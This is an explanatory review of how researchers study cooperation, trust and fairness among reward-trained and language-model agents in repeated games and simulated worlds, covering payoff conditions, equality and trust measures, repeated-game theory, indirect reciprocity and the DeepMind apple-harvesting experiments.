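# Cooperation, trust and fairness among AI agents in repeated sandbox interactions

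## Games, sandboxes and the measures of cooperation, trust and fairness

The study of cooperation among AI agents draws on game theory, experimental economics and machine learning. Researchers put two or more agents in a closed environment, give each its own payoff, have them interact many times and record whether they help one another, exploit one another or share what they earn. Economists originally designed most of the games for human volunteers, and researchers still compare the agents' results with those of humans. Interest has grown because companies have begun to use AI agents to buy, negotiate and settle disputes for people, sometimes with another AI agent as the other party.

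*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects, and uses that feedback to adapt its policy, its rule for choosing the next action. Studies of cooperation among AI agents use two kinds. Reward-trained agents are neural networks that start by acting at random. A learning algorithm then adjusts their weights, the network's internal numbers, to make rewarded actions more likely. Language-model agents run on a large language model such as Claude or GPT, wrapped in ordinary code that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness writes the prompt, reads the answer, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened. The model's weights normally stay fixed during an experiment, so the agent's only information about its partners is what the harness puts into the prompt.

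A sandbox is a closed test environment in which agents act without affecting the outside world. It can be as small as a paragraph of text with two options or as large as a simulated town. Some environments are hard to classify. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) say the simulated town in *Emergence World* is not a sandbox because it receives live news, weather and web pages, but the agents' thefts, votes and gifts change only the town. In a repeated game, the same agents play many times and can react to earlier rounds, so a choice made now can have bad consequences later.

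### Four basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso (2026) ran the game with 25 language models and the usual payoffs in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

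This is the standard case of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, state the conditions in terms of four payoffs: the reward *R* for mutual cooperation, the punishment *P* for mutual defection, the temptation *T* for defecting on a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff *S* for cooperating with a defector. A two-player game is a social dilemma when

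$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and when at least one of $T > R$ (greed) and $P > S$ (fear) also holds. The prisoner's dilemma contains both greed and fear.

The condition $2R > T + S$ affects how results should be read. Affonso also used a "harsh" variant with a temptation of 7, in which two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 points from steady cooperation. This variant is no longer a social dilemma by the definition of Du and colleagues, and a cooperation rate of one half may be the best the pair can do. In the "medium" variant, with a temptation of 6, turn-taking and steady cooperation give the same average score.

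The public goods game carries the dilemma over to groups. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and puts some amount $c_i$ of it into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays *m* tokens to every player, including those who gave nothing, so player *i* ends the round with

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + m \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

*m* is the marginal per capita return. A dilemma exists when *m* is below 1 but above 1/*n*, because a contributed token then returns less than one token to its giver but more than one to the group. In Affonso's version, four players have 10 tokens each. With *m* = 0.5, each player earns 20 if all contribute everything and keeps 10 if nobody contributes. A player who free-rides, benefiting from the others' contributions without contributing, earns 25 if the other three contribute everything, and they earn 15 each. Affonso also tested returns of 0.8 and 0.3. At 0.3, full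 contribution earns each player only 12, so the group loses little if everyone is selfish.

In the trust game, one player, the trustor, receives an endowment *E* and sends an amount *s* of it to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then returns any amount *r* between 0 and 3*s*. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses the common endowment of 10 dollars. The trustor finishes with *E* − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 3*s* − *r*. Each dollar sent adds two dollars to their joint wealth, but the trustor profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish trustor who foresees this sends nothing. According to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites, people send about half of their endowment and get back about 37 per cent of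 the tripled sum, which gives the trustor a small profit of about 11 cents for each dollar sent.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a split of, say, 100 tokens. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money takes any positive offer, and a proposer who counts on this offers a single token. Human proposers typically offer 40 to 50 tokens. A responder can reject a split they consider unfair, but loses their own share by doing so. The dictator game removes the right to reject, so any gift must have a motive other than fear of rejection.

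### How researchers measure cooperation and fairness

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that benefit the group at a cost to the chooser. For *n* agents over *T* rounds,

$$C = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_{i,t},$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is 1 if agent *i* cooperates in round *t* and 0 if it defects. In a public goods game $c_{i,t}$ can stand for the fraction of the endowment contributed. It is often useful to split the rate by what the partner did one round earlier. An agent that cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds after cooperation and 5 per cent after defection is responding to its partner, while an agent at 50 per cent in both cases is not.

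The formula requires a countable cooperative option, which simulated worlds rarely have. An agent that shares an orchard with others makes hundreds of small movements, and its restraint is a matter of degree. Du and colleagues found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness in such worlds; many papers use a task-specific measure, such as the amount of waste that agents clear from a river. Outcome measures are more widely shared, and their formulas go back to an experiment with a common stock of apples in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017).

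Let $R^i$ be the return of agent *i*, the sum of all the rewards it collects in one run of the game. The collective return is the total over all agents:

$$R_C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R^i .$$

Perolat and colleagues divide this sum by the number of time steps and call the result efficiency. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) do the same in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* but call the result collective return. The division changes the values on a curve's axis but not the curve's shape, so a reader who compares two papers has to check whether each one plots the sum or the divided value.

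For fairness of outcome the usual measure is equality, defined as one minus the Gini coefficient *G*:

$$E = 1 - G, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2n\sum_{i} R^i}.$$

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. Suppose four agents earn 10, 10, 10 and 30. Three of the six pairs differ by 20 and the rest are equal, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 20 = 120. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 60 = 480. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0.25 and equality is 0.75. The table shows this case and three others.

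| Returns of four agents | Collective return | Gini coefficient | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20, 20, 20, 0 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 60 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The group with perfect equality has a third as much wealth as the others, and every one of its members is poorer than the poorest member of the first group. The first two rows have the same values on both measures, although one agent is richer than the rest in one group and one agent has nothing in the other.

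With *n* agents the Gini coefficient cannot exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*, so equality never falls below 0.25 among four agents or 0.5 between two. The formula also assumes that returns are not negative. In the games of Hughes and colleagues an agent can fine another 50 points, and when fines push the total towards zero the coefficient stops being meaningful. Akkil and colleagues calculate the coefficient only over surviving agents, so the death of a poor agent can make the town look more equal.

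Equality describes what agents end up with. The ultimatum game shows how they divide a sum, measured by the fraction of it that proposers offer and the fraction of offers that responders reject.

Sustainability captures timing. It is the average time step at which agents receive their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right],$$

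where $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent *i* at step *t*. In a run of 1,000 steps, agents that harvest at an even pace score about 500. Agents that strip the orchard in the first 200 steps score about 100. The measure ignores quantity, however, and a group that finds one apple each at step 900 scores 900.

### How researchers measure trust

Behavioural trust is measured by how much an agent risks on another. In the trust game, it is the fraction *s*/*E* of the endowment that the trustor sends, and trustworthiness is the fraction *r*/3*s* of the tripled transfer that the trustee returns. A trustor can also send something out of generosity, which is one reason to run a dictator game alongside the trust game.

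Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, reads trust from checking instead. Four agents must assemble a password from parts that each of them knows. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part, or save the coin and risk dying from a wrong password. Since some models check a great deal out of general caution, Chen compares each model with a copy of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games:

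$$\Delta_{\text{trust}} = V_{\text{with memory}} - V_{\text{without memory}},$$

where *V* is the number of checks per game. A model that checks five times a game without memory, and twice once it remembers a reliable teammate, scores −3. More negative values mean more trust. The subtraction is the useful part of the design, because it separates what an agent has learned about a partner from the temperament it arrived with.

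Reported trust is the score an agent gives when asked how much it trusts another agent. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiation among several parties, each agent privately scores every other party from 0 to 1 after each episode. One version of the prompt tells the model to calculate the score from five kinds of conduct, such as voting against a deal that needed only one more vote to pass, but lets it choose the weights. Scores from this version reflect the researchers' list as much as the model's own judgement.

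Reported trust is easy to collect, but it may not match what agents do with money. Mannekote and colleagues asked three open models how traits such as age or openness would affect the sum a person sends in the trust game, then had the same models play people with those traits. The median rank correlation between forecast and play, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.00 to 0.83 depending on the model and the wording of the question. The models date from 2024, and they were forecasting the behavior of invented characters, not rating their trust in a partner. The result is still reason enough to treat reported trust and trust shown in play as separate measures.

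### Why one number is not enough

Pairs of agents can have the same cooperation rate and behave very differently. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, three pairs might each have a rate of 50 per cent. In the first pair, both agents cooperate for five rounds and then defect for five, earning 20 points each. In the second, the agents take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and each earns 25. In the third, one agent always cooperates and earns 0, while its partner always defects and earns 50. The collective returns are 40, 50 and 50, against 60 for full cooperation, and the equality scores are 1, 1 and 0.5. The cooperation rate does not show the breakdown in the first pair or the exploitation in the third, and the breakdown can be identified only from the round-by-round record.

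Perolat et al. and Hughes et al. both hold that no single measure can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Measures can also move in opposite directions within one experiment. Late in Perolat et al.'s training runs, efficiency and sustainability rose while agents attacked one another increasingly often. Akkil et al. score their simulated town on eleven indicators and still call the set partial. Researchers who claim that agents "became more cooperative" therefore need to name the measure they used, and preferably report a second one that could have shown otherwise.

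### Four clocks

A learning curve plots one of these measures against time. Papers define time in four different ways, and the definition determines what changes between one point on the curve and the next.

| Clock | What changes | What normally stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | The history in the prompt | The model's weights |
| Training episodes | The weights | The rules and the starting state of the world |
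| Generations | The make-up of the population | The behaviour of each type of agent |
| Days | The agents' stored memory | The model's weights |

Most language-model experiments measure time in rounds. Affonso's prompts contain the rules, a history that grows by one entry each round, and a question asking for the next move. The model in round 10 is the same as in round 1, but its prompt is longer. Any change in behaviour that the added history causes is in-context adaptation, which disappears when the experimenter clears the prompt.

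An episode is one complete run of a simulated world, after which the world resets. Reward-trained agents carry over only the changes to their weights. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the curves change direction at roughly episodes 900 and 1,500, so the agents had far more practice than any language model gets in a ten-round game. All agents learn at once, so each faces partners whose behavior keeps changing. A group of learners may therefore earn less as training goes on, even though a single learner in a fixed world tends to improve with practice.

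Over generations, selection changes how common each strategy is. Strategies that earn more get more copies in the next generation, and those that earn little die out. Suppose half of a population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and selection cuts the cooperators to a fifth of the population. The cooperation rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent although no agent has changed its behaviour. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, illustrates how much the make-up of a group can matter. In mixed groups, binding contracts at first worked better than a mediator to which agents could delegate their moves, because two of the models, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, often failed to use the mediator the group had chosen. After evolutionary pressure on the population, the two arrangements performed about equally. Affonso uses "generations" differently, to mean successive model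 releases from one company, with no selection among agents.

Simulated societies measure time in days. A town that runs for two weeks produces more text than a harness can usefully put into every prompt, so the agents write to a store and read parts of it back. Akkil and colleagues give each agent three stores: a timestamped record of events, a diary of self-written summaries, and a file on every other agent with a level of trust and labels such as ally or rival. Over the same days, agents die, votes change the rules, and news arrives from outside. A curve plotted in days is therefore the hardest to explain, because memory is only one of several possible causes.

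Some designs repeat play on two timescales, rounds within a game and games within a series. Chen's agents play eleven games of a few rounds each and carry a summary from one game to the next, which amounts to a small stored memory in addition to the prompt history.

### What "emergent" means

Papers in this field often describe cooperation, or its collapse, as emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that the word has no single accepted definition. Research on groups of agents usually calls a behaviour emergent if it arises from interaction and nobody wrote it into the rules. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) adds that one cannot attribute such behaviour to any individual agent.

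The apple experiment of Perolat and colleagues meets these conditions well. Its program specifies how apples regrow and how agents move, and contains no instruction to overharvest. An agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, whereas agents trained in a group went through a long phase of stripping the orchard bare.

It is harder to show that interaction produced cooperation in language models, because their training data includes writing about cooperation, and often about these very games. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of first rounds, when no partner had yet made a move, so interaction cannot have produced that figure. It can at most explain how cooperation changes in later rounds, which researchers can test by changing the partner and seeing whether the pattern changes too. Affonso does this with scripted opponents,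 such as one that always defects and one that copies the model's last move.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies a stricter standard, using information theory to test whether a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals. Roughly, the test checks whether the agents' joint behaviour contains information about the group's future that no single agent's behaviour contains. Riedl finds that changing the wording of the prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective. A high cooperation rate is not evidence of such integration, because ten copies of a model that always cooperate, whatever the others do, would also produce a high and perfectly steady rate.

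## What game theory predicts about repeated play

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating, so game theory predicts a cooperation rate of zero. Repetition can change the prediction, because a player who defects today may face retaliation tomorrow. Whether that threat is enough to deter defection depends first on how likely the two players are to meet again.

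### The repetition threshold

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation over the whole game. An agent that defects now earns 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round, since its best response to permanent defection is to defect as well. (A best response is the play that earns an agent most, given what the others do.) Cooperation pays at least as well if

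$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5 .$$

In general, the threshold is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). A threshold of δ = 0.5 is modest, since a game then lasts only two rounds on average. The threshold rises with the temptation to defect, reaching 0.6 in Affonso's variant with a temptation payoff of 6.

Milder punishment sustains cooperation only when future rounds count for more. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it stops retaliating as soon as the defector cooperates again. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit for tat earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

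Above the threshold, cooperation can last, but it may never start, because two agents that always defect are also playing best responses to each other, however likely another round is.

### A known last round

Now suppose both players know the game has exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both defect there. Their choices in round 9 then have no influence on round 10, so both defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument is called backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* adds that the players need not know the exact length. If they know the game cannot go beyond round 100, the argument can start there.

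The argument for defecting in every round of a fixed-length game requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A player must also expect defection in the next round from a partner who has cooperated in every round so far. Even a slight chance that the partner will not defect in every round can make it rational to cooperate for much of the game. People in long fixed-length games behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. A late drop in cooperation is therefore a more realistic sign of strategic play than defection from the start. The last round is the clearest test, because defection there gives a higher payoff whatever the agent believes about its partner.

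The unravelling also depends on mutual defection being the only equilibrium of the single round. In an equilibrium, every player plays a best response to the others. If a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, players can threaten to finish on the bad one, so cooperation can survive a known final round. Experimenters can also remove the problem by hiding the length of the game. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) did this with language models.

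### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is the central result for games without a known end. It applies when players are likely enough to meet again. For any pattern of play that gives each player a higher average payoff than the others could hold that player down to, some equilibrium produces the same average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player must average more than 1 point a round, the amount a player can always secure by defecting.

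The proof again uses the threat that any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection. Two agents might cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, averaging about 2 points each per round. With the standard payoffs, neither gains by departing from this pattern once δ reaches about 0.71. The pattern can also be unfair. If both agents cooperate for two rounds of a repeating three-round cycle, and in the third one defects while the other cooperates, the defector averages 3.67 points per round and its partner 2. The partner still does better than under permanent defection, so the arrangement holds if δ is high enough.

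Rational play in the same game can thus produce constant full cooperation, no cooperation at all, or a cooperation rate that repeatedly rises and falls between the two. Because the theory allows many patterns without predicting a particular one, observing one of them does not confirm the theory. The theory does exclude some behaviour. For example, no equilibrium includes an agent that keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects, because that agent averages 0 points, less than it could guarantee itself whatever its partner did.

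### Axelrod's tournaments and the effect of noise

Because theory leaves so much open, the political scientist Robert Axelrod turned to experiment around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched each one with every other, with a copy of itself and with a program that moved at random. Tit for tat had the highest total score. Axelrod sent the results to the 63 entrants of a second tournament, and tit for tat won again. It cannot outscore the partner it is playing, but it won because it did well with many different partners. Axelrod credited its success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates, forgives and is easy for its partners to work out. In the first tournament, the eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places.

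Later work has weakened the case for tit for tat as a general strategy. In a 2004–2005 tournament that closely replicated Axelrod's, tit for tat finished fourteenth of fifty. One of the two top programs used the first six rounds to guess which familiar strategy it was facing, then played the best reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its designer won only because he had correctly guessed which strategies others would enter. A strategy's score depends as much on its opponents as on the strategy itself. The same is true when a language model does well against a handful of scripted opponents.

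Noise does more damage. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move in 1 per cent of rounds. After one slip, they take turns defecting. Only another slip can end this, and it may lead to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. In a long game the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each player averages

$$\frac{R+P+S+T}{4} = \frac{3+1+0+5}{4} = 2.25$$

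points a round, exactly what two players would earn by tossing coins. A lower error rate delays the decline but does not change the average that the pair eventually reaches.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it also cooperates after a defection with probability

$$g = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}.$$

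With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives a forgiveness rate of one third, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the same formula and gives 25 per cent. Forgiving more often than the formula allows would let less forgiving strategies profit.

Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, earn 1 point each, and then return to cooperation. When Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let noisy strategies compete over ten million generations, 90 per cent of their runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90 per cent of those. The strategy's weakness is that it keeps returning to cooperation with a partner who always defects.

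### Indirect reciprocity

Unlike these strategies, indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others, doesn't need the same two players to meet again. Theorists study it with the donor game, in which a donor can give up *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, and the pairs keep changing. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gives each player an image score that rises when the player helps and falls when the player refuses. Discriminators help only recipients whose score is high enough.

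In the simplest version a player's image is good or bad and depends only on that player's last action as a donor. Suppose that everyone else discriminates but gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. A donor who refuses saves *c* now. When this player next needs help, the new donor knows about the refusal with probability *q*, and in that case withholds *b*. The expected loss is *qb*, so cooperation can be stable only if

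$$qb > c .$$

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, donors must know the recipient's image in more than a third of meetings. Players must also interact often enough for the loss to affect them. The average number of rounds must exceed (*qb* + *c*)/(*qb* − *c*), which is 2 in this example if everyone's image is known.

The condition is harder to meet in large groups. In one set of simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, about ten random onlookers saw each interaction, whatever the group size. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population on average in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

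Another flaw of image scoring is that a discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses standing too. Sigmund (2012) points out in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* that punishing therefore harms the punisher. Players who help everyone avoid this harm and leave the punishing to others, which makes them second-order free-riders. Once the defectors are gone, unconditional helpers and discriminators earn the same payoff, and chance alone can make the helpers more common. When too few discriminators remain, defectors can invade again. The simulations repeated this cycle endlessly, so cooperation can collapse after a long stable period even if the rules stay the same.

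The solution is to consider whom a donor refused to help. Of 256 possible rules for judging a donor by the action and both players' reputations, only eight sustain cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what these "leading eight" norms have in common. Good donors help good recipients, and a donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. Good donors can refuse bad recipients and stay good, and bad donors can become good again by helping good recipients. Refusing a bad recipient therefore doesn't lower a donor's payoff, whereas a second-order free-rider keeps giving up payoff to help bad recipients. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a norm under which helping a bad recipient even makes the donor bad.

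Such norms tolerate many mistakes as long as everyone shares the same record. If a fraction *μ* of judgements is wrong, the stability condition of Glynatsi and colleagues for stern judging reduces to (1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the norm is stable as long as fewer than a third of judgements are wrong.

Private records are far more fragile than shared ones. If one observer misjudges a donor, observers will also disagree about whoever next refuses to help that donor, and the disagreement spreads. Sigmund reports simulations in which the smallest departure from perfect information left stern judges doing no better than players who decided by tossing a coin. Cooperation in a sandbox should therefore depend a good deal on whether the agents consult a common record or each keep their own, as in the simulated town of Akkil and colleagues.

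### Selection by imitation

The invasions and cycles above come from selection among strategies. In the standard model, the replicator dynamic, each generation multiplies a strategy's share of the population by its payoff divided by the average payoff. In an even mix of unconditional cooperators and defectors, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3, so the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 33 per cent in one generation and to 18 per cent in the next. Repetition can reverse this decline. When matches last ten rounds, tit for tat spreads among unconditional defectors once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, because its players earn 30 points with each other and lose little to defectors.

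For agents that copy one another, researchers often use the Fermi rule. An agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and adopts the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta f}},$$

where Δ*f* is the other's payoff minus its own and β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β = 1, the agent copies an equal earner half the time and someone who earns one point more 73 per cent of the time.

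Under this rule, an agent spreads by earning more than the agents it is compared with, even if it earns little. In a public goods game, an agent always earns more than group members who contribute more than it does. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove the same for a game in which a group must reach a target to avert a possible disaster. If missing the target does not make disaster certain, the smaller contributor has the higher expected payoff, whether or not the group succeeds.

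The effect can favour even an agent that harms itself. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and every contributed token pays 1.2 tokens to each player, so that contributing is profitable even for a selfish agent. If all contribute everything, each earns 48. If one contributes nothing, it earns 46 and the other three earn 36 each. The agent loses 2 tokens by withholding but ends up 10 ahead of the others, and within this group they will tend to copy it. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) defines spite this way, as a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more.

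In a larger population, most contributors are in groups without the spiteful agent and still earn 48. If groups of four form at random, the average contributor earns more than the spiteful agent once the population exceeds 19. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) develops the general theory for finite populations. Population size made a similar difference when Huynh and colleagues applied the Fermi rule to language models. The rule favoured the smallest contributor in a single group of six, but in a larger mixed population it favoured an agent that contributed exactly its fair share at moderate and high risk.

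### What the models assume about the players

These game-theoretic models assume that players want points. A language model reads its payoffs as text in a prompt, and the way it is built does not guarantee that it will maximise them. None of the five language models that Huynh and colleagues tested against fixed partners consistently played a best response.

Game theory also treats the players' choices as independent. Two copies of a deterministic model that receive the same prompt will make the same move, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. A high cooperation rate in self-play, where every agent is a copy of one model, may result more from this symmetry than from the threat of retaliation.

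Sigmund notes that reciprocity of either kind depends on players acting consistently enough for their past behavior to help predict their future behavior. This consistency is less certain with AI agents than with people, because an operator can replace the model or prompt behind an agent's name between interactions.

Imitation requires agents to see one another's strategies and payoffs. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) call this often unrealistic even for humans, and cite an experiment in which imitation failed to explain up to 38 per cent of strategy changes. Agents that learn from their own rewards don't need this information, but whether they cooperate depends on how they learn. In the review's two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was high when agents gave weight to both past experience and future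 rewards, and defection prevailed when they discarded past experience or gave little weight to future rewards.

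## Agents trained by reward in simulated worlds

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and each learns from its own rewards. In 2017, two teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method to train agents on small grid maps where apples grow and the agents compete for them. Unlike in a game defined by a payoff table, no single action on these maps counts as cooperating.

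### How a group learns

Training repeats one loop millions of times. Each agent receives a partial view of the map and chooses an action, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam. The simulator computes the next state from all the agents' actions. Each agent then receives its own reward and uses it to adjust its network.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each agent a network that estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the future reward agent *i* can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After a step that brings reward $r_i$ and leads to situation *s′*, the agent works out how far the outcome beat or missed that estimate:

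$$\delta = \bigl(r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr) - Q_i(s,a).$$

Here $V_i(s')$ is the highest estimate for any action in the new situation, and the discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts.

Suppose the current estimate is 2. The agent eats an apple worth 1 point and reaches a position whose best action has an estimate of 3. With γ at 0.99, the error δ is 1 + 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 1.97, and the agent raises its estimate by a fraction of that. The agent makes some moves at random and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The share of random moves falls from 100% at the start of training to 10% at the end.

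The formula includes only agent *i*'s reward. Other agents affect its learning only by changing what happens after each action, and no agent reasons about how the others learn. Later studies mostly use algorithms such as PPO, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but the training loop is the same.

### Sequential social dilemmas

In such a world, cooperation is a property of a whole policy. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a game played over many steps, with separate sets of cooperative and defecting policies. The long-run payoffs of these policies must satisfy the conditions on *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* given earlier. To estimate the four payoffs, they train agents under different conditions, sort the resulting policies by a measure such as how often the agents fire, and play the policies against one another.

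Four payoffs cannot describe a larger group. Hughes and colleagues instead compare what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of cooperators around it changes. Let *C*(*k*) and *D*(*k*) be these two payoffs when *k* of the other *n* − 1 agents cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

$$C(n-1) > D(0), \qquad C(n-1) > C(0),$$

and if *D*(*k*) exceeds *C*(*k*) when *k* is small (fear), when *k* is large (greed), or both. A plot of the two curves is a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. This definition has no counterpart to the condition 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so it does not rule out games in which taking turns at exploitation beats steady cooperation.

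### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples that are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is out.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs for 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each and varied both delays. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less so where apples were plentiful and removals short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose. Most versions of the game that met the definition of a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a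 peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with them.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the radius or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

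The learners' own settings also affected cooperation. In repeated-game theory, giving more weight to the future makes cooperation easier to sustain, but in both of these games, agents with a higher γ defected more readily. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this is because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, so a short-sighted agent gives it little weight. The theory also relies on retaliation, which these agents are poorly equipped for because each chooses its action from its current view of the map, with no record of who fired earlier.

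Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less likely to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so the extra capacity helped with the harder skill in each game. A low rate of defection in Gathering may therefore mean only that the agents have not learned to hit their rivals.

### The orchard and its three phases

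Perolat and colleagues used the same kind of learner for twelve agents sharing an orchard. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of regrowing its apple if more than four apples remain within two squares, 5 per cent if three or four do, and 1 per cent if one or two do. If none remain, nothing regrows there until the episode ends. One hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

The first phase, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, lasts until about episode 900. The agents wander at random at first, apples stay plentiful, and the group's harvest is close to the highest it will ever reach. The agents soon stop firing because it brings no benefit. In the second phase, tragedy, every agent has learned to harvest quickly, and together they strip the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, the group collects less than half as many apples as it did when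 the agents moved at random.

Maturity begins around episode 1,500, as the agents learn that removing a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for themselves. They gradually start to fire the beam when apples are more plentiful too. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the trees recover, and the total harvest climbs slightly above its starting level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the episode, even late in training. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a later study that uses a version of this game, accordingly attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors and not to voluntary restraint, though the curve of collective return alone might suggest that the group was learning to cooperate.

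Keeping others out also changed who got the apples. When only one of the twelve agents could fire, it took over a small territory, kept the trees there healthy and earned more than the others. The others generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire, walls that made a region easier to defend increased inequality. On one map with a richer region, the agents that did not learn early to keep others out never caught up.

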